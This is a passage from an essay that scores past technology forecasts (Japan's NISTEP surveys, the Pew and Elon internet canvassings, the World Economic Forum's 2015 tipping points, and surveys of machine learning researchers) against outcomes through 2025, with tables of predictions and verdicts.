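| AI that mimics the brain's thought process | Fifth (1992) | 2017 | Partly realised by the end of 2009 | Too loose to date |
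| Software that beats the shogi champion | Sixth (1997) | 2013 | On a 2018 list of AI topics with visible progress | 2017 at the latest |

The forecast date for databanks was a few years too late, as were RAND's dates for storing and searching records. The forecast for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, was also good. In 2017 a program called Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin, the titleholder named in the survey topic. Programs may have been strong enough a few years earlier, so the experts were at most about four years too early. They had a clear target, and shogi programs had been improving steadily for years in games anyone could watch.

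The ISDN topic counts as a failure because the experts named the wrong network. But they were right that people would want to exchange data with almost any country, and by 2004 people were doing so over the internet. Similarly, a topic from the fourth survey forecast that scrambled electronic newspapers would be broadcast to subscribers by 2001. The panels attributed its failure to low demand, although by 2009 a great many people were reading newspapers on a screen.

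Programming by voice also failed for lack of demand. That was a fair verdict in 2009, because dictating code word by word is slower than typing it. Voice programming became useful only when AI systems could turn an ordinary spoken request into a working program. The experts of 1977 were about thirty years too early, and they are very unlikely to have had such systems in mind.

The verdict on brain-like AI is the least convincing of the six. In 2009 no program could hold an ordinary conversation or reliably identify what was in a photograph. Simple neural networks, which loosely imitate brain cells, had existed since the 1950s. If they were enough for "partly realised" in 2009, they would also have been enough in 1992, when the experts forecast brain-like AI for 2017. Yet Yokoo lists it among thirteen topics that came about more than five years early. The list also includes "an interface directly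 connecting the brain and a computer", forecast for 2020. This topic requires much less than RAND's panels expected from such a link, which was a boost to human intelligence.

### What the committees left out

A realisation rate covers only the topics included in a survey. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the roughly 10,000 topics in all twelve surveys for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The fourth survey had 13 such topics, the fifth 14 and the sixth 10. The number then fell to five in the seventh, one in the eighth and none in the ninth, which NISTEP published in March 2010. It rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

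Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect these numbers with the AI research booms of the 1980s and 2010s, with a delay of a few years while the committees chose and tested their topics. The ninth survey, which had 832 topics and a horizon of 2040, came out about two years before neural networks began to transform the field. Its committees may have covered parts of AI under other names, such as robotics or translation, but they evidently did not regard AI itself as a technology to watch over the next thirty years. Later evaluations of the 832 topics will not count this omission as an error.

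## The Pew and Elon University canvassings of internet experts

Respondents to Japan's surveys mostly predicted when a technology would arrive. In 2004, Pew Research Center and Elon University, in North Carolina, began asking specialists how the internet would affect society by a given year. Their canvassings up to early 2014 were about 2014, 2020 or 2025, years that have now passed.

The survey series began with a study of past predictions. Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) report in *The Future of the Internet* that a class at Elon had gathered more than 4,000 predictions about the internet that some 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. The project was modelled on a 1983 book by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool about early forecasts for the telephone. The organisers then asked many of the same people to predict the next ten years.

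### Scenarios, pairs and yes-or-no questions

| Dates of the survey | Respondents | Target year | Choice offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September–November 2004 | 1,286 | 2014 | Agree, disagree or challenge the prediction |
| November 2005–April 2006 | 742 | 2020 | Agree or disagree |
| December 2007–March 2008 | 1,196 | 2020 | Mostly agree or mostly disagree |
| December 2009–January 2010 | 895 | 2020 | One of two opposite scenarios |
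| August–October 2011 | 1,021 | 2020 | One of two opposite scenarios |
| November 2013–January 2014 | 2,551 | 2025 | Yes or no, or an open question |

The organisers wrote the scenarios to provoke debate. Anderson and Rainie (2006), in *The Future of the Internet II*, say they drew on industry reports and predictions by leaders in science, business and politics, and put several ideas into each scenario to elicit long answers. Many respondents therefore agreed with part of a scenario and rejected the rest. In 2010 and 2011, respondents chose between two opposite futures, with no middle option, and could then explain each choice at length.

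About half of the 2004 respondents had been online before 1993, and many respondents to later surveys were prominent engineers, academics or executives. But the invitations also spread through forwarding and mailing lists. In 2008 the organisers counted 578 respondents as experts and 618 as other interested people. Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet in a new survey* (2008) gives results for the experts alone and for all respondents. The share agreeing with each of the eight scenarios differed by no more than four percentage points between the two sets of results.

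### Fourteen forecasts and what happened

The six canvassings contained about 55 items, and the table covers fourteen whose outcomes are clear enough to judge. The verdicts and the evidence for them are best estimates from general statistics and news, and do not come from the organisers. The shares cover all respondents, except for the 2008 items (phones, copyright, internet design, and voice and touch), where they cover only the 578 experts.

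| Forecast | Target year | Agreed | Did it happen? | Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one devastating attack on information networks or the country's power grid | 2014 | 66% | No | Serious attacks, but no long or widespread outage in the US | Fairly high |
| 90% of Americans online at home over much faster connections | 2014 | 52% | No | About 70% of adults had broadband at home | High |
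| Most students in virtual classes for part of the school day | 2014 | 57% | No | Under a third of US college students took any online course, and far fewer schoolchildren did | High |
| More than half of American votes cast online | 2014 | 32% | No | Some states took ballots online, mainly from voters overseas | High |
| Very cheap mobile access for anyone, anywhere | 2020 | 56% | No | About 7% of people had no mobile broadband signal | High |
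| City-states, company-based groups and the like replace national boundaries | 2020 | 52% | No | National governments closed their borders in the pandemic | High |
| Phone as the main internet connection for most people in the world | 2020 | 77% | Mostly | About half of humanity, and most internet users, went online by phone | Fairly high |
| Strict copyright controls, with automatic billing | 2020 | 31% | No | Piracy continued, and most paying users had subscriptions | Fairly high |
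| Original design of the internet refined, not replaced | 2020 | 78% | Yes | The basic protocols still dated from the 1970s and 1980s | High |
| Voice, touch and typing in the air all common | 2020 | 64% | Partly | Voice assistants and touchscreens were common, but projected keyboards were not | High |
| Most people work in online and phone applications, not PC software | 2020 | 71% | Mostly | Email, documents and meetings had largely moved online, but much office software still ran on PCs | Low |
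| "Semantic web" achieved, with a clear difference to average users | 2020 | 41% | No | Search engines used parts of it, which few users noticed | Medium |
| Payment by phone nearly eliminates cash and cards | 2020 | 65% | No | Cash and cards made up about three quarters of American payments | High |
| AI and robots displace more jobs than they create | 2025 | 48% | Probably not | US employment grew by more than 20 million | Medium |

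The most common answer was right on seven items, wrong on six and partly right on one, which seems no better than guessing. On five of the seven correct items, most respondents who took a side expected little change. The other two, about phones and online applications, correctly predicted a large change. Someone who had rejected every change on the list would have done better, with eleven correct answers.

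That comparison is somewhat unfair to the respondents, because the organisers wrote bold scenarios, and those with several parts usually fail. The choice of items also matters. Two predictions for 2014 probably came true, though they are harder to judge: the growth of extremist groups online (48% agreed, 22% disagreed) and more arrests based on surveillance through networked devices (59%). Still, the respondents mostly didn't reject the bold scenarios, though they were free to do so.

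The most accurate forecast of change was also the one for which respondents had the most help. *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) reprints the background that respondents read before the question on phones. According to that background, poorer countries with nearly three quarters of the world's people had accounted for 5% of internet users in 1997 and just over 30% in 2005. The scenario put their share at 50% or more by 2020, a level the trend would have reached by about 2012. Anyone who extended the trend would have agreed with the scenario, as 77% of the experts did.

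Strong agreement was not a reliable sign that a forecast would come true. All three items in the table with more than 70% agreement did come true, at least for the most part. The 2004 forecast of a devastating attack, which was wrong, fell below that level only because about one respondent in six skipped the question. Among those who answered, 79% agreed, compared with 78% for the phone scenario.

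### Attacks, money and the semantic web

Whether the predicted attack happened depends on the meaning of "devastating". By the end of 2014 hackers had disrupted banks and government websites in Estonia, and a computer worm had wrecked centrifuges in Iran. In April 2013 attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California, but the operators rerouted the power and avoided a blackout. These attacks were serious, but none devastated a country's networks or power grid. Fox and colleagues note that some respondents challenged the prediction because they did not expect an attack to kill anyone or cause a very long outage, and those respondents were right. The first blackout that hackers are known to have caused was in Ukraine in December 2015, and it lasted a few hours.

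Ten years after the first survey, the organisers asked a similar question about 2025. Elon University's *Elon & Pew Research look at the chances of major cyber attacks* (2014) describes a canvassing of 1,642 people, most of whom expected attacks to increase. Many also expected a major attack to do widespread harm to a nation's security and its ability to defend itself. The new wording was easier to satisfy in one respect, because an attack on any nation would count. Attacks did increase. The best candidate for a major attack is NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. It might count under a lenient reading of the prediction, but a strict reading would require that it made Ukraine less able to defend itself.

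The forecast about money failed more clearly. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Money in a Mobile Age* (2012) reports that 65% chose the scenario in which people in advanced countries would pay by phone and hardly need cash or cards by 2020, and 33% chose the opposite. The opposite scenario correctly predicted that cash and cards would still dominate, and even phone payments usually came from a card account. But it also predicted that mobile payments would not have "gained a lot of traction", and by 2020 paying with a phone was ordinary in many shops.

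This was purely a forecast of adoption, because the technology already worked in 2011. Its spread depended on whether shops would buy new terminals and whether customers saw a reason to give up a card that took two seconds to use.

The respondents were more cautious about the semantic web. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, wanted to label information on web pages so that software could understand it and run errands for people. In his best-known example, a program finds a physiotherapist for somebody's mother and fits the appointments around her children's schedules. *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) found that 47% of respondents expected the project to fall short by 2020 and 41% expected it to succeed. Among the 371 longtime experts, the split was 52% to 38%. The sceptics were right about 2020. Software that could attempt such errands arrived a few years later,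 but it worked mainly by reading ordinary web pages.

The verdict on online applications is the least certain in the table. Pew Research Center's *The future of cloud computing* (2010) reports that 71% supported the full statement, which included a prediction that most people would not do their work with software running on a general-purpose PC. Whether that was true in 2020 depends on how one classifies a word processor that runs on a laptop and saves its files to a distant server. The statement also included a prediction that developers would write mainly for phones and the web, which is much easier to accept as correct.

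Some items can't be scored. In *The Future of the Internet*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) report that 76% of respondents agreed that by 2020 the internet would have made people more intelligent, and 80% that the popular gadgets of 2020 would often come "out of the blue". There is no measure that would settle the first, and almost any outcome would satisfy the second. A 2008 scenario on tolerance was easier to score because it included measures such as less violence and fewer hate crimes. Experts rejected it by 56% to 32%, and they were probably right, since American police recorded about as many hate crimes in 2020 as in 2008.

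The counts of responses tell us little when opinion is divided, as it was in 2006. As Network World pointed out at the time, most of the seven scenarios split the respondents roughly evenly, and the largest majority was 58%. That majority expected technology "refuseniks" to form a separate culture and some of them to turn to violence. People did burn down phone masts in 2020 because of rumours about 5G, but they organised on social media and had not withdrawn from modern life.

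### The jobs question of 2014

Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) had the closest split on any question about AI in the series. The organisers invited more than 12,000 people, and 1,896 answered the question of whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of those, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

Respondents had to answer yes if they expected any net loss of jobs, whether they thought machines would remove 1,000,000 jobs and create 990,000 or cause mass unemployment. Pew's summary nevertheless describes the 48% who answered yes as foreseeing the displacement of "significant numbers" of both blue-collar and white-collar workers. Many of them did write about people who would never find work again and about a breakdown of social order. The 52% who answered no also expected machines to take over many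 existing jobs, but thought that people would invent enough new ones.

The United States had about 138 million jobs on company and government payrolls when the survey closed in January 2014, and about 159 million at the end of 2025. Unemployment fell over the same period from 6.6% to about 4.4%. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs rose from about 76% to about 81%. World unemployment, which is hard to measure, was around 5% in 2025, about one percentage point lower than in 2014.

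These figures rule out the most pessimistic forecasts for 2025, but they don't show whether machines removed more jobs than they created. Employment also depends on population, interest rates and public spending, and in 2014 the American economy was still recovering from a deep recession. A net loss of a million American jobs to machines over those twelve years would not show up in the totals, because it would average about 7,000 a month in a country where some five million people leave or lose a job every month.

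More direct evidence is scarce. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which regularly counts announced job cuts in the United States, found that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts in 2025. But employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or may stop hiring without announcing anything. By late 2025 fewer people in their early twenties were working in some occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, and economists disagreed about the cause. There is no comparable count of the jobs that machines created, and "displaced" is as ambiguous here as it was in RAND's 1964 forecast about office workers. The answer was probably no, at least up to the end of 2025.

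The majority was probably right, but it is hard to give the group much credit. About 75 more people answered no than yes. If 40 of those who answered no had answered yes, the group would have been counted as wrong, though its members would have known practically the same things. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of more than two percentage points, so a 52% result would have been hard to distinguish from an even split.

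Treating the 48% as a probability, which it wasn't, doesn't help in judging the group's accuracy. Its Brier score would be 0.23 if the true answer is no and 0.27 if it is yes, both close to the 0.25 for answering 50%. A group that splits almost evenly can't score very well or very badly.

An even split also doesn't show that each respondent was unsure. Frick (2014), in *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, treated the disagreement as the main finding and warned that it should not comfort people who feared for their jobs. The title describes the respondents as a group better than it describes them individually. One respondent, the journalist John Markoff, thought the matter was too hard to predict and complained that the survey didn't offer that answer. But many others wrote as if the answer were obvious, and about half of the respondents must have been wrong.

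The split was still useful as a warning. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst who answered the survey, cited an estimate by two Oxford researchers that automation could affect up to half of all jobs. A reader who had seen only that figure might have thought experts agreed that mass displacement was coming, but the canvassing showed that they disagreed. It gave governments no basis for either planning on mass unemployment by 2025 or ruling it out.

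### Right answers for poor reasons

Respondents' explanations for their answers on jobs varied a good deal in quality. Some said no because they thought twelve years was too short. Jari Arkko, who chaired the main standards body for the internet, wrote that some of these technologies would take a long time to deploy at scale. David Clark of MIT doubted that autonomous devices would be truly autonomous by then. Arkko's argument has held up well, and Clark was right about most machines, although some taxis were driving themselves by 2025.

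Others said no because they thought AI would stay limited. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, listed creativity and problem-solving among the things machines couldn't do. Michael Glassman, an education researcher, expected people to be surprised at how limited AI turned out to be. By the end of 2025 AI systems were writing a large share of new software and solving difficult mathematical problems, so this was a poor reason for an answer that was probably right, and it would be a poor basis for a forecast about 2035.

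Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave a third reason. He expected machines to reduce the hours people worked, which would keep the number of jobs steady. The number of jobs rose, but the average working week in American companies stayed at about 34 hours.

Among those who answered yes, Boyd expected widespread driverless vehicles to immediately eliminate the jobs of taxi and truck drivers. The United States still had more than two million truck drivers in 2025. Alex Howard, a writer in Washington, more modestly predicted a substantial impact on back-office workers such as transcriptionists and paralegals. That forecast was much more accurate, particularly for transcription, though such an impact doesn't amount to a net loss of jobs across the economy.

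The two sides agreed more about the technology than about its effects. The vast majority of respondents expected AI and robotics to be part of daily life by 2025, in fields including health care, customer service and home maintenance. They were right about AI, which hundreds of millions of people were using every week by then. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, expected searching with Google to become a conversation, which was possible by 2025. Robots mostly did not become common, apart from vacuum cleaners and warehouse machines. The 2014 respondents did much better on language than RAND's panel, but like that panel they were too hopeful about robots.

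The other canvassings for 2025 provide less evidence about accuracy. Most of the more than 1,600 people who answered a question about the "Internet of Things" expected a large expansion in connected appliances, vehicles and wearable devices, which happened. Another 1,867 answered an open question about digital life, and a common opinion was that the internet would become "like electricity", less visible but more important. This is a sensible description of 2025, but it would already have been fairly accurate in 2014.

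### How much the written answers are worth

The organisers have always said that the counts are not the main purpose of the canvassings. In 2008 a note under the results called the phone prediction "not a formal forecast". Elon University describes the written answers from that year as the most valuable data in the study. In 2010 the organisers warned participants that they would probably struggle with most of the choices, and hoped the difficulty would inspire them to explain their answers.

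Many of the 61% who in 2010 chose the scenario of an internet with few restrictions wrote that their answer was a hope, and not necessarily what they expected. The count alone would make them look more confident than they were. Similarly, Elon University notes that relatively few of the 65% who chose the scenario about phone payments expected cash or cards to disappear entirely, so on a strict reading, some of them chose a statement they didn't quite believe.

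Some of the comments on money were also more accurate than the majority's answer, and three of them together explain quite well why the majority was wrong. Amber Case, who ran a location-technology company, pointed out that cheques and cash had survived the arrival of credit cards, and expected phones to become one more way to pay. Fred Stutzman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, said "legacy infrastructure" would slow the change and suggested 2030 as the date. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft thought everything would depend on whether the card industry could make more money by changing.

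But the canvassings produced thousands of comments, so some were bound to be right, and those are easy to find once the outcome is known. Others were wrong. In 2004 Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrote that the internet would replace schools. In the second survey Michael Dahan, a professor in Israel, expected every newborn child in industrialised countries to have an implanted chip before 2020. The format gave readers at the time no reason to trust Stutzman over Dahan. The organisers picked many of the published quotations because they were provocative, so even the proportion of good comments in the reports is weak evidence of how accurate the respondents were as a whole.

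A fair test would draw comments at random and have judges score them without knowing who wrote them. Many would be too vague to score, and hardly any came with a probability. Planners can use the written answers to learn what might speed a technology up or hold it back, but not how likely each possibility is.

The counts also seem to have been forecasts, despite the disclaimer. In 2010 and 2011 the survey asked people to choose the more likely of two futures, and choosing one is a forecast, even if a reluctant one. The organisers publicised the results as forecasts too. Elon's 2008 announcement listed as a key finding, without a percentage, that the mobile device "will be the primary connection tool". According to the cover of the 2010 report, experts say the internet will enhance our intelligence. Most people who read about these surveys in headlines would not have seen the disclaimer.

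In the first canvassing, in 2004, Fox and colleagues asked respondents which changes they had expected over the previous decade that had not happened. Respondents were startled by how little schools and universities had changed, since many people in the 1990s had expected them to adopt the internet quickly. In the same survey, 57% agreed that most students would be spending part of their school day in virtual classes by 2014, but that didn't happen until a pandemic closed the schools in 2020.

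## The World Economic Forum's 21 predictions for 2025

Pew's question about jobs in 2025 included no figure that would settle the answer. The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, asked about the same year but set numerical thresholds, such as 10% of cars or 90% of people. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports the results, based on 816 responses in March 2015 from executives and experts in information and communications technology.

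One of the Forum's councils chose 21 "tipping points", which it defined as moments when a technological shift reaches mainstream society. For each one, respondents picked a range of years, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The report gives the average expected year for each tipping point and the share of respondents who expected it within ten years. That share was above 50% for 20 of the 21, and above 80% for 11.

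The survey's ten-year mark was March 2025, but the report describes these answers as expectations "by 2025". Scoring them at the end of 2025 gives the respondents nine extra months.

### How dropping "never" changed the dates

The report excluded "never" answers when it averaged the years. It discloses this, and an appendix gives the share of "never" answers for every item. The Forum considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number, such as 50 years, but thought this less sound. It could have avoided the problem by using the median, which doesn't require a number for "never" as long as fewer than half of respondents choose it.

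Suppose that nine people answer a question like the Forum's. Two say 2020, two say 2025, two say 2030 and three say "never". The average of the six dates is 2025, but the middle answer of all nine people is 2030. If the two people who said 2030 switch to "never", the published average moves earlier, to the middle of 2022, even though the group has become more sceptical and five of the nine now think the event will never happen.

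The real survey shows a milder version of this. The report gives 2024 as the year when household devices would account for more than half of home internet traffic, and 2025 as the year when 5% of consumer products would be 3D-printed. Yet fewer respondents expected the home traffic change by 2025 (70%) than the 3D printing one (81%), because 18.6% had answered "never" on home traffic and only 2.3% on 3D printing.

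An AI machine on a company's board of directors drew the largest share of "never" answers, 30.5%. The report excluded those respondents when it calculated the average date, 2026. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023), an article by the legal researcher Floris Mertens, cites a World Economic Forum survey for the claim that human directors would routinely share power with artificial ones by 2026. He probably means *Deep Shift*, but its date was for the first AI on any board, not for boards in general.

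The shares for 2025 don't have this problem because they count all respondents. They show whether a majority expected each item to happen by 2025, though they are not probabilities.

### Seven items that depend on the reading

Fourteen of the 21 predictions clearly failed. Whether the other seven came true depends on how one reads them. Under a strict reading, the development the report describes must have happened in full and after the survey, while under a generous reading anything that fits the wording counts, even if it happened before 2015.

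The forecast of a robotic pharmacist had come true four years before it was made, if robots that prepare medicines count. A hospital pharmacy at the University of California, San Francisco, was already using such robots in 2011, and UCSF (2011) reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses. Nextgov's *Robo Apothecary Passes Drug Test* (2011) used the phrase "giant robot pharmacist". But pharmacists also check prescriptions and advise patients, and according to Drug Topics' *UCSF launches automated pharmacy* (2011), the hospital did not expect the system to reduce its need for pharmacy staff.

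The best candidate for the 3D-printed car is the Czinger 21C, a Californian sports car. RM Sotheby's *What Czinger's $2.5 Million Result Means for the Marque's Future* describes it as a production car with a planned run of 80, and says that printed metal parts make up just over 20% of it. Those parts include important ones, such as the rear subframe and the gearbox case (ASME, *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars*), but most of the car is not printed.

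One prediction was that 80% of people would have a digital presence. According to the report, this had meant a mobile phone number, an email address and perhaps a personal website ten years earlier. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 74% of people used the internet in 2025, which is too few to meet the prediction. It also estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over owned a mobile phone in 2026, and the figure for 2025 was probably a little lower but still above 80%. The prediction was therefore correct if a phone number is enough and children under ten are excluded. Including them lowers phone ownership to about 70%.

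Of the seven, the prediction of an AI board member has the strongest claim to have come true. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, but Mertens points out that VITAL had only "observer status", because Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI, which the fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI, which had one vote on a board of seven, took part in a board meeting two weeks later. Computer specialists who spoke to Fergana News dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt. Most countries' company law allows only people or legal entities to be directors, so it is doubtful whether SKAI is one in the full legal sense.

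Two more predictions are open to dispute. The report predicted that a government would replace its census with "big-data sources". Denmark had replaced its census with official registers in 1981, but no government had replaced one with phone or web data by the end of 2025. The report also predicted that a government would collect tax through a blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind bitcoin. Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin from 2018, but a payment company converted the money and the state received dollars.

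The last of the seven is a city of more than 50,000 people with no traffic lights. The prediction referred to a "smart city" that manages its traffic with sensors and data. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, has about twice that many people and already used police officers instead of traffic lights to direct cars.

### The outcomes at the end of 2025

On a strict reading, none of the 21 predictions came true, or one did if SKAI counts as a real director, while on a generous reading seven did. A judge who allowed loose wording but required something new to have happened since the survey might count four as true: the digital presence, the car, the tax and SKAI.

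The table uses official and industry figures where they exist. Besides ITU's figures, these include the number of connected devices from IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) and sales of internet-connected glasses from UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026). Transforma Insights' count of connected devices agrees closely with IoT Analytics'. The other outcomes are best estimates from general statistics and news.

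| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Strict | Generous | Situation at the end of 2025 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | No | No | Such clothes were rare, and probably under 10% of people wore even a smartwatch | Best estimate |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | No | No | Only 74% of people were online | ITU |
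| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89.2% | No | No | About 21 billion connected devices, so each would need nearly 50 sensors | IoT Analytics |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | No | Yes | Robots prepared doses, and people did the rest of the job | UCSF, Drug Topics |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | No | No | The leading maker had sold about 9 million pairs, under 1% of all glasses in use | UploadVR |
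| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | No | Yes | 74% online, but more people had a phone number | ITU |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | No | Yes | A run of 80 cars, each just over 20% printed | RM Sotheby's |
| First government to replace its census with big-data sources | 82.9% | No | Yes | Several countries used official registers | Best estimate |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | No | No | None on sale | Best estimate |
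| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | 81.1% | No | No | Well under 1% | Best estimate |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | 80.7% | No | No | Fewer than 90% owned a mobile phone of any kind | ITU |
| 90% of the population have regular internet access | 78.8% | No | No | 74% | ITU |
| Driverless cars make up 10% of US cars | 78.2% | No | No | A few thousand among more than 280 million vehicles | Best estimate |
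| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No | No | No such transplant | Best estimate |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | No | No | Human auditors ran and signed the audits, often with AI tools | Best estimate |
| First tax collected by a government via a blockchain | 73.1% | No | Yes | Some governments accepted bitcoin through payment companies | Best estimate |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances and devices | 69.9% | No | No | Video alone made up more than half | Best estimate |
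| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | No | No | A small fraction, even with services such as Uber | Best estimate |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | No | Yes | Thimphu, since before the survey | Best estimate |
| 10% of world output stored on blockchains | 57.9% | No | No | All cryptocurrencies were worth about 2.5% of a year's output | Best estimate |
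| First AI machine on a corporate board | 45.2% | No | Yes | SKAI, with one vote of seven and doubtful legal status | Samruk-Kazyna, Fergana News |

Most respondents leaned towards "by 2025" on every item except the last. They were right on one item under the strict reading and six under the generous one. Someone who answered "not by 2025" every time would have been right on 21 and 14, respectively.

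The generous score probably overstates the respondents' accuracy. They could tick "it has already happened", and if most of them had counted a hospital robot as a robotic pharmacist, the average date for that item would have been far earlier than 2021. The average dates for the census, the city without traffic lights and the AI board member are also well after 2015. Most respondents therefore seem to have had something new in mind, as the strict reading requires.

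### Agreement was no guide to success

The three items with the most support all failed on any reading, and the one with the least support perhaps has the strongest case for having come true. The seven items that passed on a generous reading averaged 74% support, while the fourteen clear failures averaged 79%. When each pass is paired with each failure, the pass had more support in 45 of the 98 pairs, which is about what chance would give.

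So few predictions passed that a modest relationship in either direction can't be ruled out. Under the strict reading, nothing or almost nothing passed, so no test is possible. But a planner in 2015 who gave priority to the items with over 90% support would have prepared for connected clothes and unlimited free storage. Respondents expected the storage earliest of all the items, by 2018 on average. Google offered unlimited free storage for compressed photos from 2015 but withdrew it in 2021, so even in rich countries the trend was away from what they predicted.

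### First instances and mass adoption

Eight of the 21 predictions required only a first instance of something, such as one transplant or one city, while the other 13 required mass adoption. On the generous reading, six of the eight first-instance predictions came true, but only one of the 13 adoption predictions did, and that one (the digital presence) counts only under a very weak definition.

Respondents didn't expect this difference. Their average support was 74% for the first instances and 79% for mass adoption, or 78% and 79% without the prediction about an AI board member. They apparently gave little weight to how many adopters each kind of prediction needs, which is one willing organisation for a first instance and millions or billions of people for mass adoption.

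Predictions of a first instance also benefit more from loose wording, because a judge can search the whole world for a single case that fits. The two that failed on any reading, the printed liver and the implanted phone, have no near equivalent that a judge could count instead. The six that passed needed technology that mostly existed already and an organisation that wanted to use it or to announce that it had.

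Most of the adoption predictions missed by a wide margin. The predicted share of connected glasses was more than ten times the actual share. Even in 2015, simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on the prediction that 10% of vehicles on US roads would be driverless. That is nearly 30 million vehicles, and Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year. Driverless models would have had to make up about a third of all sales from 2020 onwards, and none was on the market in 2015.

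The prediction about internet access came closest to coming true. Most respondents expected 90% of the world's population to be online by 2025. According to ITU, the share reached 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026. It was 43% in 2015, according to the report, which said it would reach three quarters "in only a few years". The share had risen by about 27 percentage points in the ten years before the survey, and adding another 27 would have given a forecast of 70%, much closer to the 2025 result than 90%. The remaining growth may be slow, because those still offline are disproportionately poor. Only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

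The blockchain prediction failed even though bitcoin grew a great deal. The report valued all bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of world output, so reaching the 10% threshold required a 400-fold rise in that share. (At March 2015 prices, the actual value was only about $4 billion.) By the end of 2025, bitcoin was worth roughly 1.5% of a year's world output, about 300 times its true share in 2015. Respondents who expected a boom were right, but the threshold was too high. The question is also slightly confused, because it compares what people own, which a blockchain records, with what the world produces in a year.

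### What critics said in 2015

An early critic of the report, the technology writer Sammartino, objected in *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology* that its definitions were too simple, that it ignored people's incentives, and that the average of many opinions may match nobody's view. He also noticed the problem with the traffic-light prediction, and claimed that hundreds of cities of that size already had no traffic lights, though he didn't name any.

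His attention to incentives helped him judge several items well. He doubted that pharmacists, who have a strong lobby, would let robots replace them. He thought an AI would get a seat on a board, but mainly for publicity. Sceptics said much the same about SKAI ten years later. He also expected household devices to produce little internet traffic because most send only short signals.

But the same reasoning misled him about driverless cars. He argued that people would switch as soon as they could, since they could sleep on the way or send the car out to earn money, and that their share might pass 50% by 2025. That was much further from the truth than the survey's 10%. He explained plausibly why people would want the cars, but not how long it would take to make them work or to replace the cars already on the road.

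The press was less critical. Quartz's *Survey* called 3D printing a technology that "still hasn't revolutionized any industry", but said the printed liver might not be too hard to believe. It also cited the 5% threshold for printed consumer products as a sign that 3D printing would hardly affect everyday goods. But 5% would have been an enormous change. The report put the 3D printing industry at $3.3 billion in 2014, while 5% of the world's consumer goods would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

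## The surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace put similar questions to machine learning researchers, who were building the technology themselves, unlike most respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) analysed the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and another team ran a reworded version in 2019. Ten years had passed since the first survey by June 2026, so the dates for most of its forecasts have now passed.

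### Thirty-two milestones

Besides human-level AI, survey respondents forecast when each of 32 specific tasks would be feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so between 24 and 52 people forecast each one. The task descriptions were much more precise than RAND's. A laundry robot had to work "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and a machine mathematician had to devise theorems as well as prove them.

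Some respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which often implied a later arrival, and Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers. People who later scored the forecasts used only the named years, and the figures below are based on those too. On that basis, 28 of the 32 milestones had a median date within ten years, compared with 20 using the averaged figures.

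### The score after six and a half years

Levermore checked the milestones in February 2023. Because "feasible" meant a laboratory could do the task within a year, he tested the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for somebody to do it. The experts' answers implied that AI would have reached about nine milestones, and he judged it had reached ten.

After he corrected two verdicts, the experts' Brier score was 0.21. He calculated that it would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times nearer. He concluded that the experts were fairly accurate and that their results should slightly raise confidence in their longer-range forecasts.

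These comparisons depend a good deal on how he rounded probabilities down to the nearest stated figure (or up to 10% if they were lower), because many dates fell just inside the cut-off. Of the seven milestones he scored at 50%, five had median dates of 5 or 5.5 years, so all five would drop to 10% if every date were a fifth later.

A smoother method is to draw a straight line between the stated years and read off the probability at five and a half years. The experts' forecasts then score 0.22, compared with 0.23 if their dates are made 1.5 times later and 0.25 if they are made 1.5 times sooner. The original dates still score best, but there is almost no evidence against the later ones.

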